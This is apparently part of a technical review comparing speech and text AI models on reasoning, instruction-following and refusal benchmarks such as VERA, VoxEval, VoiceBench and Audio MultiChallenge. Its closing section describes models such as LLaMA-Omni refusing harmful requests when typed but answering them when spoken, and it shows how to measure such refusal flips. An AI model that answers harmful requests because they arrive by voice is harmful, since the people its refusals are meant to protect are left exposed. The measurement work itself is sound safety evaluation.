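A closed gap on easy questions is also weak evidence about hard ones, because a model can process speech slightly worse than text and still get nearly everything right in both. Easy tests stop registering progress, too. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports the developer's own figures, in which the new version scored 98.5% on Big Bench Audio, 0.3 points below its predecessor. On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several spoken turns, it improved from 47.1 to 52.2. Anyone can download the Big Bench Audio questions, so some newer models may have been trained on them.

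The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. Questions in three of the four categories have two possible answers, so a system that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would still score 37.5%. Moshi scored only 4.4%, which means it mostly failed to give a usable answer, so its score is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

### VERA's harder questions

One GPT Realtime release scores 83.3% on Big Bench Audio, but apparently the same release got 6.1% of spoken competition problems right in a study from the same period. The study, *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), introduced the VERA benchmark, which has five tracks, each built from a text benchmark. The tracks are Math (problems from AIME, an American school competition), Web (facts that take a long search to find), Science (graduate-level questions), Factual (short facts) and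 Context (finding an earlier passage in a long conversation).

The researchers began with about 22,000 questions. One language model removed those that needed a diagram, were hard to pronounce or gave a listener too many names to remember. A second rewrote the rest as someone might ask them aloud, adding friendly openings and spelling out numbers and symbols, so that "≥" became "greater than or equal to". A third scored each rewritten question for how natural it sounded, how easily a synthesiser could read it and whether it still required the same reasoning. The 2,931 questions that passed averaged 9 out of 10. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and used a synthesiser called Higgs-Audio v2 to read all 2,931 aloud.

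VERA gave the text models the same rewritten prompts, so differences in wording don't explain the results. It transcribed the spoken replies, had GPT-4o mark each answer three times, and took the majority verdict. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human markers 97.8% of the time.

| Track | Items | GPT-5, typed, low effort | GPT-4o, typed | GPT-realtime, spoken | LiveAnswer cascade, spoken |
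|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 115 | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| Web | 1,107 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Science | 161 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| Context | 548 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Factual | 1,000 | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| Average | | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 27.0 |

The average gives each track equal weight. GPT-5 at high effort had the best text result, 54.0%, and GPT-realtime had the best voice result, 11.3%. GPT-realtime trails GPT-5 at low effort by 40.4 points (95% interval 37.7 to 43.2), too large a difference to be due to chance. Some individual results are less stable than the average. GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 competition problems at low effort but only 73 at high effort, so the well-known 74.8% comes from the better of two runs.

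Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to voice systems having to answer in real time. A text model can draft a solution, detect a mistake and start again before it gives an answer. A voice model that has to keep a conversation moving starts speaking almost at once and can't take back what the listener has already heard, so an early mistake carries through the rest of the reply.

Their main evidence is what they call a low-latency plateau. Among the voice systems that began to respond within 1.5 seconds, Gemini-2.5-Flash-audio scored highest, at 10.3%, and began after 0.87 seconds. Qwen2.5-Omni began after 0.06 seconds and scored 0.9%. The text models that scored around 50% took 4.5 to 36 seconds to produce their first word.

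To test whether haste was the whole problem, the researchers used Audio Flamingo 3, which has a mode that reasons before it answers. In that mode, the delay grew from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and the average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. They conclude that thinking time brings a negligible benefit, but the test is weak because the model solved none of the competition problems in either mode. A model that can't do a problem at all will gain little from a few more seconds. In later results, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gained about 25 points from more effort, so reasoning time can help voice models a great deal, at least on problems within their reach.

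The second experiment separated reasoning from speech. In LiveAnswer, a cascade the researchers built, Microsoft's Azure service transcribes the question and GPT-5 works on it using web search and a code interpreter. A faster model, Llama-3.3-70B, turns GPT-5's intermediate notes into a running explanation that a speech synthesiser reads aloud. While waiting for GPT-5, Llama can acknowledge the question or say that it is still thinking. The listener heard something after 10.5 seconds on average, most of it spent on transcription, and the full answer took about a minute more.

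LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the spoken competition problems, compared with 6.1% for GPT-realtime. Most of the difference between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 on these problems disappears when GPT-5 does the reasoning, even though the question and answer are both spoken. LiveAnswer still scored 15.7 points lower than GPT-5 did on the typed problems. Lin and colleagues mostly blame the narrating model, which introduced contradictions as it rephrased GPT-5's notes. Transcription errors in formulas would also lower the score. Grading GPT-5's written answers before the narrating model rephrases them would separate the two causes.

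LiveAnswer got almost nothing right on Context. That track requires the exact words of an earlier passage, so a narrator that paraphrases will fail it however good the reasoning was. Lin and colleagues suspect a fault specific to the system. Without Context, LiveAnswer averages 33.7% and GPT-5 at low effort averages 44.4%, so the gap shrinks from 24.7 points to 10.7. The two systems did not differ significantly on Web.

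### What VERA's gap contains

VERA compares voice systems with text models that took longer to answer and were often built differently. Lin and colleagues chose this baseline because, they argue, a voice model with typed input is still designed to respond quickly, so using it would mix the effect of speech with the effect of that design. Their broad baseline suits a customer, but the gap then includes the effects of speed and every other difference between the models.

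GPT-4o's typed scores give a rough idea of how much those differences matter. GPT-4o is an older text model that answers without a long chain of thought, and it began responding after 1.04 seconds. It averaged 16.5%, not far above the plateau and only 5.2 points above GPT-realtime. The other 35.2 points of the 40.4-point gap lie between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which both received typed questions. If GPT-realtime's abilities resemble GPT-4o's, nearly nine-tenths of the reported gap is unrelated to speech. OpenAI's text models also had web search in these tests and GPT-realtime did not, which may account for some of the remaining 5.2 points, particularly on Factual.

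Google's models appear to be a closer pair, judging by their names, and both could search the web. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 39.6% with typed questions, and its audio version averaged 10.3% with spoken ones. Here too the text model took far more time, producing its first word after 26.7 seconds, compared with 0.87 seconds for the audio model. These figures don't show how the audio version would have done with typed questions under the same time limit.

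The irreversibility of speech is a poor explanation for some of the voice systems' low scores. Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal and Audio Flamingo 3 answer in text, yet they averaged between 1.4% and 3.3%, well below GPT-realtime, which answers in speech. Their scores more likely reflect limited ability on hard questions. Running the same models on typed questions would have tested this.

Context is also a poor measure of how much speech lowers performance. Its spoken question lasts about four seconds, and the voice systems receive the long conversation as a text document. The gap of 71.5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime is the largest of the five, but most of the input was written in both cases, so the gap probably reflects how the two models handle long documents more than the effect of speech.

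Lin and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the study a diagnosis of current systems, not a controlled experiment, and write that they can't isolate the causal effect of modality. Elsewhere they are less careful and say that modality constraints, rather than model capacity, drive the loss. The LiveAnswer result doesn't support that claim, since replacing the reasoning model recovered most of the loss on competition mathematics. VERA does establish that the fast voice products of 2025 were poor at hard problems, and that their users could have got much better answers by typing to a slower model.

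In the study, GPT-5 sorted the systems' wrong answers into 16 types. GPT-realtime and Gemini's audio model tended to give fluent, complete answers that were wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni more often gave no final answer, while LiveAnswer added unsupported facts and contradicted itself more than the average system.

### A closer baseline on mathematics

*VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to vary the difficulty while staying closer to one model. It converts 13,938 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU into speech, leaving out one of the 57 subjects, high school computer science, because it contains program code. For the mathematics questions, GPT-4o first rewrote the formulas in words, so that "4 ÷ (2 + 8)" became "four divided by the sum of two and eight".

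The first models tested couldn't do the mathematics at any level. The best of them, GLM-4-Voice, scored about 26% on elementary and high school questions and 27% on college ones, when guessing among four options gives 25%. The models did worse when given spoken examples of step-by-step reasoning. GLM-4-Voice fell to 5% on high school questions, and using GPT-4o to pick out the answers, in case simple text matching had missed them, didn't change that. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model often didn't name an option. Models this weak can't be used to measure the effect of question difficulty.

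*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* tested stronger models in 2026. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio with their original text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gaps therefore include any forgetting during speech training, but these models are much more closely matched than GPT-realtime and GPT-5. The table gives spoken scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni score | Gap | Kimi-Audio score | Gap |
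|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings (StoryCloze) | 83.9 | 5.4 | 66.6 | 22.6 |
| Exam questions (VoiceBench's MMSU) | 61.3 | 9.6 | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 81.5 | 4.2 | 83.7 | 2.0 |
| School science, easy (ARC-Easy) | 94.9 | 1.2 | 95.2 | 0.9 |
| School science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 86.1 | 3.0 | 88.2 | 1.0 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 72.8 | −4.8 | 82.9 | −14.8 |
| **Average of the six** | 80.1 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 3.5 |
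| Elementary mathematics | 74.3 | 7.9 | 66.1 | 16.1 |
| High school mathematics | 62.6 | 18.7 | 59.7 | 21.6 |
| College mathematics | 47.8 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 50.0 |
| **Average of the three** | 61.6 | 19.7 | 52.1 | 29.2 |

Qwen2.5-Omni's average gap rises from 3.1 points on the ordinary tests to 19.7 on mathematics, and within mathematics it grows with each level of difficulty. This is the best evidence here that the gap widens with difficulty, because the baseline uses the same text model throughout. Someone who tested only on ARC-Easy, with 95% correct and a gap of 1.2 points, would have thought the problem was solved.

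The low averages on the ordinary tests somewhat understate both models' losses. On PIQA, each model did better from speech than its text model did from typed input, which offsets some of the losses on other tests. Without PIQA, the average gap is 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 7.1 for Kimi-Audio. Over all six tests, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average gap of 4.3 points, so Qwen2.5-Omni loses no more on questions of this kind than a system that works from a transcript.

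The college result appears to rest on only about 46 questions, because every percentage reported for it is a whole multiple of 1/46. VoxEval has 100 college questions, but the paper used only recordings shorter than 30 seconds, which probably excluded many of them. On a 46-question set, the text model would have got 37 right and Qwen2.5-Omni 22. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 14 to 51 points. The gap is real, but its size is very uncertain, and it counts for a third of the 19.7.

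Poor recordings are an unlikely cause of the gap. TextPro-SLM, the model that the paper introduces, passes the text model a transcript and scored 76.3% on the same mathematics, 5.0 points below the typed score, so the words were evidently recoverable from the sound. If the text model received its questions in symbols and the speech models received theirs in words, some of the difference would come from the wording, but TextPro-SLM's small gap suggests that this effect would be small.

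A limit of 512 tokens on the replies could matter more. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a model that explains at greater length can run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. *Is Text All You Need?* reports that a model trained only for reasoning often began explanations that a token limit cut off when it was given spoken BIG-Bench Hard questions, and 20.9% of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could find. The figure was 0.8% for a related model trained on three tasks. The first model scored 28.6% and the second 43.5%, but the difference shrinks from 14.9 points to 7.8 when only replies with a readable answer are counted. Repeating the VoxEval comparison and counting the replies that hit the limit, separately for text and speech, would help show how much the limit matters there.

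### Why the gap can grow with difficulty

A gap that grows with difficulty doesn't have to mean that speech interferes with reasoning in particular. A small, constant handicap would look the same. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 99% of the time from text and 97% of the time from speech, and reaches the right answer only if every step succeeds. For a problem of n steps, the gap is then

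gap = 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ

| Steps | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 91.3 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 22.7 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

The handicap per step is 2 points in every row, but the gap rises to more than 20 points and then falls again because neither version can solve the longest problems. The formula only illustrates the pattern, since real mistakes aren't independent of one another and a misheard number causes an error before the first step. Still, it helps explain why results on easy, medium and very hard tests can look contradictory. For the leading systems, Big Bench Audio now resembles the rows near the top of the table. VERA's Web track resembles those near the bottom. GPT-5 scored only 12.3% on it from text, so no gap there could have exceeded 12.3 points.

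The most informative questions are therefore the ones the model answers correctly about half to nine-tenths of the time when it reads them. A tester can find them by first running a large pool of questions in typed form. The final typed score should come from a fresh run, because questions chosen for their good typed results tend to score slightly lower the second time, and reusing the first scores would bias the measured gap. Choosing questions by the typed scores of a different model of similar strength avoids this problem.

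Unlike reasoning problems, short factual questions involve hardly any steps. On VERA's Factual questions, GPT-realtime scored 27.4% and typed GPT-4o scored 37.5%, but only GPT-4o had access to search. Misheard names are the most important failure in such questions, so the tester should check the names in the recordings separately from the overall word error rate.

VoxEval shows that averages over subjects can hide large differences between voices. Changing the speaker usually moved a model's overall score by a point or two, but Cui and colleagues found many individual subjects where the change exceeded 10 points. Shifting the pitch of the voice by up to five semitones lowered the overall score of a cascade of Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 45.7%, and that of GLM-4-Voice by about 4 points. To support a claim that a model knows medicine or law as well from speech as from text, a test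 needs enough questions in that subject and more than one voice.

### Results from late 2026

*ConvexLLM* (2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison, with typed and spoken scores from the same small model. It describes three versions built on the text model Qwen3.5-2B, with the same speech encoder and final training but different adapters. Over eleven VoiceBench tasks, typed input beat speech by 2.9 points with C-GATE, the paper's own design, by 3.9 with an ordinary adapter of a few network layers, and by 7.4 with a third design called Q-Former. The choice of adapter alone can therefore more than double the gap. The ordinary adapter gave the most accurate transcripts, with a word error rate of 2.1% on clean recordings, but not the smallest gap. VoiceBench contains nothing as demanding as competition mathematics, so these gaps should be compared with Qwen2.5-Omni's 3.1, not its 19.7.

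Since VERA, the largest change in how commercial voice products handle hard questions is delegation to a text model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* claims that GPT-Live-1 substantially outperforms its earlier Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA and BrowseComp, the benchmarks from which VERA drew its Science and Web tracks. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the biggest gains came on tasks that the voice model handed to the text model GPT-5.5. This fits the LiveAnswer result, in which a strong text model recovered most of the loss on mathematics. The paper also notes that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own predecessor. To measure the remaining gap, a tester would give GPT-5.5 the same GPQA questions in writing, at the effort level that GPT-Live uses, and compare its score with GPT-Live's.

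Researchers have also begun to treat reasoning and speech as separate variables. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) trains the same model with and without reasoning text and tests both versions on Spoken-MQA, a set of single-step and multi-step spoken mathematics questions. VERA lacked this control. Testing both models on typed versions of the questions as well would show whether reasoning narrows the gap or raises spoken and typed scores by the same amount.

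People also tend to state spoken problems in pieces, as they remember a figure late or correct themselves. *SCB* (Vesessook and Ruangtanusak, 2026) divided each of 103 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a text benchmark, into separate facts. Voice systems received the original problem in one turn, all the facts together in one turn, or the facts one at a time over several turns. Four commercial systems scored between 5.0 and 25.3 points lower when the facts came one at a time instead of together. With 103 problems, 5 points is only about five answers, but 25 points is hard to attribute to chance. LEGO, a speech pipeline from the researchers' own company that explicitly keeps track of the conversation, scored 77.5% in all three conditions. Since the problems were spoken in every condition, these losses measure the effect of spreading a problem over several turns. Measuring how much speech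 adds to the loss would require typing the same facts, one turn at a time, to the same model.

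## Measuring the gap in following instructions

Benchmarks measure instruction following by checking whether a response meets requirements that a program can verify, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A user might ask for at most 50 words, a reply in French, or an answer that avoids the word "very". If someone asks for the capital of Australia in exactly one word, "Sydney" passes and "It's Canberra" fails, even though Canberra is the capital. IFEval, a text benchmark from 2023, consists of requests with such constraints, and several spoken tests use its items or method.

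Someone can do well on a speech benchmark overall but less well on items that require the output to meet a specified condition. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, a trained annotator scored 90.1% overall and Qwen3-Omni scored 74.4%. On the items where a program checked whether the output met a specified condition, Qwen3-Omni scored 88% and the annotator 79%.

Papers use the same name for results from two set-ups. In the first, the user speaks the instruction, and the speech-text gap is the difference between the model's score on that instruction and its score when the same instruction is typed. In the second, the tester types an instruction, such as "Transcribe the speech in capital letters", and attaches a recording for the model to work on. This second set-up measures how well a model still follows typed instructions after its training on speech. It can't measure the gap,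 because nobody speaks the instruction.

### One request, typed and spoken

Suppose the request is "Give me tips for sleeping better in three bullet points, with no commas." A synthesiser can read it as written because every part of it is a word. But if a recogniser transcribes "no commas" as "no comments", one of the two constraints is lost, even though the word error rate is only 1/13, or 8%. The model then fails, even if it answers the slightly different request very well.

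Suppose the model hears the request correctly and writes three bulleted lines, the second of which is "Keep the bedroom dark, quiet and cool". A program counts three bullet markers and finds a comma, so the reply meets one of the two constraints. It scores half a point for accuracy per constraint but zero for accuracy per request, because a request counts only if the reply meets all its constraints.

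If the model speaks the same reply, a listener can't hear whether it meets either constraint. If a tester transcribes the audio, the speech recogniser adds the commas, so the check measures the recogniser's punctuation. Some models also produce their reply as text, which a program can check, but the listener never sees it. For a voice assistant, it makes more sense to ask for something a listener can hear, such as exactly three tips, each under ten words.

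| Constraint | Check in a written reply | Check in a spoken reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | count them | count them in a transcript, after deciding whether "25" is one word or two |
| Required or forbidden word | search the text | search a transcript, and listen again where the recogniser may have confused similar sounds |
| Opening or closing phrase | compare the first or last words | the same, from a transcript |
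| Language | identify it from the text | identify it from the sound |
| Three bullet points | count the markers | count the points, since the markers are silent |
| Capitals, commas, quotation marks, JSON | search for the characters | no equivalent |

### When the user speaks the instruction

For the IFEval part of VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues kept only requests with fewer than 50 words. For each measure, they averaged the scores from a strict and a looser version of the check. The results below are from 2024 and are in percent, with gaps in percentage points.

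| System | Requests, typed | Requests, spoken | Gap | Constraints, typed | Constraints, spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 65.4 | 8.5 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 5.8 |
| Cascade, Whisper and GPT-4o | 77.7 | 73.2 | 4.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech-native | 28.7 | 20.7 | 8.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 6.1 |
| DiVA, speech-native | 68.7 | 34.9 | 33.8 | 76.3 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
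| LLaMA-Omni, speech-native | 45.4 | 10.2 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 19.6 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio, speech-native | – | 74.9 | – | – | 77.2 | – |
| Moshi, full-duplex | – | 6.4 | – | – | 13.8 | – |

DiVA and LLaMA-Omni use the same speech encoder as the cascades, Whisper-large-v3. The cascades lost at most 8.5 points, so the recordings were clear enough to transcribe, and most of the loss in DiVA and LLaMA-Omni happened after the encoder. Qwen2-Audio has about the same gap in points as the Llama cascade, but only because its typed score was so low. It lost 28% of the requests it could follow in typed form, while the cascade lost 12%.

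Moshi has no typed score, so its 6.4% may reflect a weak text model as much as trouble with speech. GPT-4o-Audio has no typed score either, but it did about as well on spoken requests as the cascade with GPT-4o, so in 2024 a speech-native model could already roughly match a text model working from a transcript.

The gap for cascades can be much larger than VoiceBench suggests. In *SEA-HELM Audio*, Adila, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two cascades on 105 spoken IFEval requests in each of four languages. In both cascades, the same language model answered the original text and the recogniser's transcript. The open cascade used the regional model SEA-LION with a Qwen recogniser or, for Tamil, the specialised MERaLiON recogniser. The commercial one combined ElevenLabs' recogniser with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each cell gives the typed score, the spoken score and the gap.

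| Language | Open cascade | Commercial cascade |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.1 → 69.5 (27.6) | 97.1 → 76.2 (21.0) |
| Indonesian | 94.3 → 61.0 (33.3) | 89.5 → 58.1 (31.4) |
| Malay | 84.8 → 52.4 (32.4) | 80.0 → 60.0 (20.0) |
| Tamil | 87.6 → 47.6 (40.0) | 81.9 → 41.9 (40.0) |

Adila and colleagues attribute the losses to single misheard words. A model can usually still answer a multiple-choice question after mishearing a noun because the context gives the answer away, but the rest of a request doesn't show whether the limit was 50 words or 15. The explanation is plausible, though they don't show how many failures began with a lost constraint.

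The way the items were prepared is another likely cause. VoiceBench first rewrote its requests in a speakable form, but here a synthesiser read the requests exactly as written, so the recordings may have lost or garbled any brackets or asterisks that show the required format. That would help explain why the English gaps are several times as large as those of VoiceBench's cascades.

The claim that speech harms instruction following more than multiple-choice answers is also uncertain. In English, the only language with both tests, the open cascade lost 27.6 points on instructions and 18.5 on multiple choice, and the commercial one lost 21.0 and 15.5. Each instruction gap was measured on 105 requests and has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the differences between the two tests could be due to chance. The largest instruction gaps were in Indonesian, Malay and Tamil, which had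 no multiple-choice test.

### When the instruction is typed and the recording is spoken

Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025) designed *Speech-IFEval* to test whether a model that does badly on speech benchmarks fails to understand the speech or fails to follow instructions. They give the model a typed instruction and a recording. Each instruction combines an existing task, such as transcribing the recording or naming the speaker's emotion, with a constraint that has nothing to do with the recording's content. For example, a model told to transcribe in capital letters passes if it writes in capitals, even if the transcript is wrong.

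The test has three parts:

- **Closed questions** with a constraint on capitals, an opening or closing phrase, quotation marks or JSON, a structured data format.
- **Creative writing** with a constraint on bullet points, a required word or the length.
- **Chain of thought**, where the instruction asks the model to reason step by step.

A program checks the first two parts, and GPT-4o judges the third. The instruction-following rate is the unweighted average of the three. For LTU-AS, an early speech-native model, it is (28.83 + 47.75 + 11.00)/3 = 29.19%.

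A low rate might only mean that the model grew out of a weak text model, so Lu and colleagues also test the original text model. It can't take in sound, so it receives a typed description of the recording, with the transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion. The forgetting rate is the relative change between the two:

forgetting rate = (rate of speech model − rate of text model) / rate of text model

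LTU-AS grew out of Vicuna 7B, which scored 64.73%, so its forgetting rate is (29.19 − 64.73)/64.73 = −54.90%.

| Speech model | Original text model | Text model's rate | Speech model's rate | Points lost | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.73 | 29.19 | 35.5 | −54.90 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.07 | 36.89 | 37.2 | −50.20 |
| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.34 | 60.20 | 13.1 | −17.92 |
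| DiVA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.53 | 76.13 | 16.4 | −17.73 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.53 | 89.23 | 3.3 | −3.57 |

The forgetting rate is the change from the text model's score as a percentage of that score, so a loss is negative. It is easy to confuse with the speech-text gap, which is measured in points. SALMONN lost more points than LTU-AS but has the better forgetting rate because its text model, Vicuna 13B, started with a higher score. DeSTA2 kept nearly all of its text model's compliance, so training on speech doesn't have to cause forgetting.

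Speech models might follow instructions less well than text models because training damaged them, as the term "forgetting" implies, or simply because their input contains encoded sound. An experiment on SALMONN points to training. SALMONN learned to handle speech mostly through a small set of weights added to the text model, and these can be turned down after training. At an eighth of their normal strength, with the same recordings in the input, the instruction-following rate rose from 36.89% to 68.06%. But the same change raised the word error rate on transcription from 2.6% to 11.1% and reduced accuracy at recognising the speaker's gender from 72.5% to 1.5%.

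VoiceBench's typed scores can be used to check for forgetting without any recordings. LLaMA-Omni followed 45.4% of typed requests, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the text model it was built from, followed 73.9%. The same formula gives a forgetting rate of −38.6%. Because both models received typed requests, this drop must come from training.

A model that follows typed instructions well may follow spoken ones poorly. In VoiceBench, DiVA followed 69% of typed requests but only 35% of spoken ones. It also followed 76% of the typed constraints in Lu and colleagues' Speech-IFEval, though that figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because the two tests use different constraints. Four of the seven constraints that a program checks in Speech-IFEval (capitals, quotation marks, JSON and bullet points) mean nothing in a spoken reply.

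Adding a constraint to an instruction can make a model's answer less accurate. Qwen2-Audio named the speaker's emotion correctly 67.5% of the time, but only 39.5% of the time when the instruction also specified a format. LTU-AS's word error rate rose from 17% to 179%; the rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert more words than the speaker said. Testers often specify a format to make scoring easier, but with models like these, doing so lowers the accuracy they are trying to measure.

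Typed instructions remain common in tests of speech models. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026), for example, still uses Speech-IFEval, which has typed instructions. *Do What I Say* (2026) tests how much this choice affects scores, using typed and human-recorded versions of the instructions for nine tasks, including translation, summarisation and answering questions about a recording. When the output was text, models scored significantly better with typed instructions than with spoken ones. When the output was speech, they did as well or better with spoken instructions. The scores measure overall task quality, so a lower score could mean that a model broke the instructions or that it followed them but did the task less well.

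### Instructions that last a whole conversation

People also give instructions that are meant to apply to later turns, such as "keep your answers to one sentence" or "when I say 'summary', switch to a list". *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests these in 120 of its 452 conversations. People recorded the user's side without a script, over three to eight turns. Every model receives the same history, with the user's turns as recordings and the assistant's turns as text, and produces only the last reply. OpenAI's o4-mini then checks the text of that reply against criteria written by people. The reply passes only if it meets all of them.

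Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed about 65% of the instruction conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 57%. GPT Realtime passed 27% when it replied in text and 20% when it replied in speech. GPT-4o Audio Preview passed more in speech (30.8%) than in text (27.5%), but the difference is four conversations, so the effect of speaking the reply is uncertain. All the models did worse on conditional rules, like the one about "summary", than on rules that always apply.

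These scores are low partly by design. The people recording the conversations talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped when the model failed, so the test consists of conversations in which one of those two models failed. Both probably score lower than they would on ordinary conversations, and comparing them with other models is somewhat unfair.

In another respect the test is easier than real use, because the assistant's earlier turns already follow the user's rules and the model can copy the pattern even if it missed the rule. Gosai and colleagues think this is why performance on instructions held steady or improved as the recordings got longer, while performance on some other abilities fell. In a live conversation, the earlier replies are the model's own, so if it breaks a rule in one reply, it may copy that mistake in the next.

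"MultiChallenge Audio" is a different test from Audio MultiChallenge. It is a synthetic-speech version of the text benchmark MultiChallenge, and GPT Realtime's developers reported results on it before Audio MultiChallenge existed. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes one such version, which leaves out items with many symbols, tables or web addresses. This version presents the earlier turns as text when the model replies in text and as speech when the model replies in speech, so a difference between the two results combines the effects of input and output.

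Audio MultiChallenge has no typed condition, so it can't measure the gap between spoken and typed requests. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) adds one. It uses 354 of the conversations, leaving out those that depend on background sounds, and recreates them in nine more languages with synthetic voices. The typed version keeps every hesitation and self-correction, such as "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5". The table covers the criteria for lasting instructions, about 2,780 per model across the ten languages. Its percentages and gaps are calculated from the paper's counts.

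| Model | Typed | Spoken | Gap | Met only from text | Met only from speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 85.8 | 86.3 | −0.5 | 168 | 182 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 65.6 | 64.0 | 1.7 | 269 | 223 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.0 | 71.4 | 4.6 | 283 | 155 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 75.1 | 69.2 | 5.9 | 329 | 164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2 | 75.0 | 11.1 | 415 | 106 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 81.7 | 50.5 | 31.2 | 977 | 112 |

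This is the best current evidence on the gap in following instructions, and the gap now depends mainly on the model. Qwen3.8 Omni, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse-Spark score within 5 points of one another on typed requests but up to 36 points apart on spoken ones. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so an independent repeat would be useful, although the judge was again o4-mini and the code is public.

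The gap can differ widely between languages. In English, Muse-Spark met 86.3% of the instruction criteria from text and 66.9% from speech, a gap of 19.4 points. In Japanese, it met 81.2% from text and 36.1% from speech, a gap of 45.1 points. The English recordings are human and the Japanese ones synthetic, but this is unlikely to explain the larger gap in Japanese, because replacing the English recordings with a synthetic voice changed Muse-Spark's share of fully successful conversations by only 0.3 points.

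Qwen3.8 Omni has no overall gap between speech and text, but with spoken requests it missed 168 (7%) of the criteria it had met with typed ones. The paper treats these cases as abilities lost in the change to speech, but some may be chance differences that would also appear between two typed runs.

To find where in the conversation the losses arise, the researchers also had each model transcribe the user's turns, then replaced some of the recordings with the model's own transcripts. The figures are the percentage of conversations in which the model met every criterion, across all the abilities tested, not only instruction following.

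| Model | All speech | Earlier turns as text | Last turn as text | All turns as the model's transcripts | Original typed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 38.6 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 60.9 |

Muse-Spark recovered most of its loss when it could read its own transcripts, so it had recognized most of the words well enough but failed to use them. Measured per recording, there is no sign that older turns are harder for the model to use than the last one. Replacing the earlier turns with text raised its score by 20.1 points, and replacing the last turn raised it by 6.2. The conversations average 5.2 user turns, so the larger gain came from replacing about four recordings, or 4.8 points for each. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the speech's position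 from the effect of its amount.

In most voice products, the longest-lasting instructions come from the developer, in a typed system prompt. None of these tests covers that case, because Speech-IFEval has typed instructions but only one turn, and in Audio MultiChallenge the user speaks the rules. A tester could take the conversations with fixed rules, move each rule into a typed system prompt and leave the other turns as speech. If the model then follows rules that it broke when the user spoke them, developers can rely on the system prompt for important requirements, though the model would still break rules that users set by voice.

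## Measuring whether refusals stay the same

Most speech-native models were developed from text models that already refused harmful requests, and testers need to know whether they still refuse when someone speaks the request. LLaMA-Omni refused nearly all of VoiceBench's harmful requests in text but few in speech, a failure any test would catch. Many newer models refuse more than 90% in both forms. Testers still need to find out whether these models refuse the same requests in both, which they can't learn by comparing the two refusal rates.

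### Why two refusal rates are not enough

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 200 harmful requests, each once in writing and once as a recording.

| | Refused in speech | Answered in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in text | 170 | 16 |
| Answered in text | 4 | 10 |

The model refuses 186 typed requests (93%) and 174 spoken ones (87%), a gap of 6 points. That is a net difference of 12 refusals, but the outcome changed in 20 pairs (10%). The model answered 16 requests only when they were spoken and 4 only when they were typed. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points.

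The same two rates are compatible with anything from 12 to 40 flips:

| | Refused in both | Only in text | Only in speech | In neither | Flips | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips possible | 174 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 6% | 0.67 |
| The example | 170 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Most flips possible | 160 | 26 | 14 | 0 | 20% | −0.10 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

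κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

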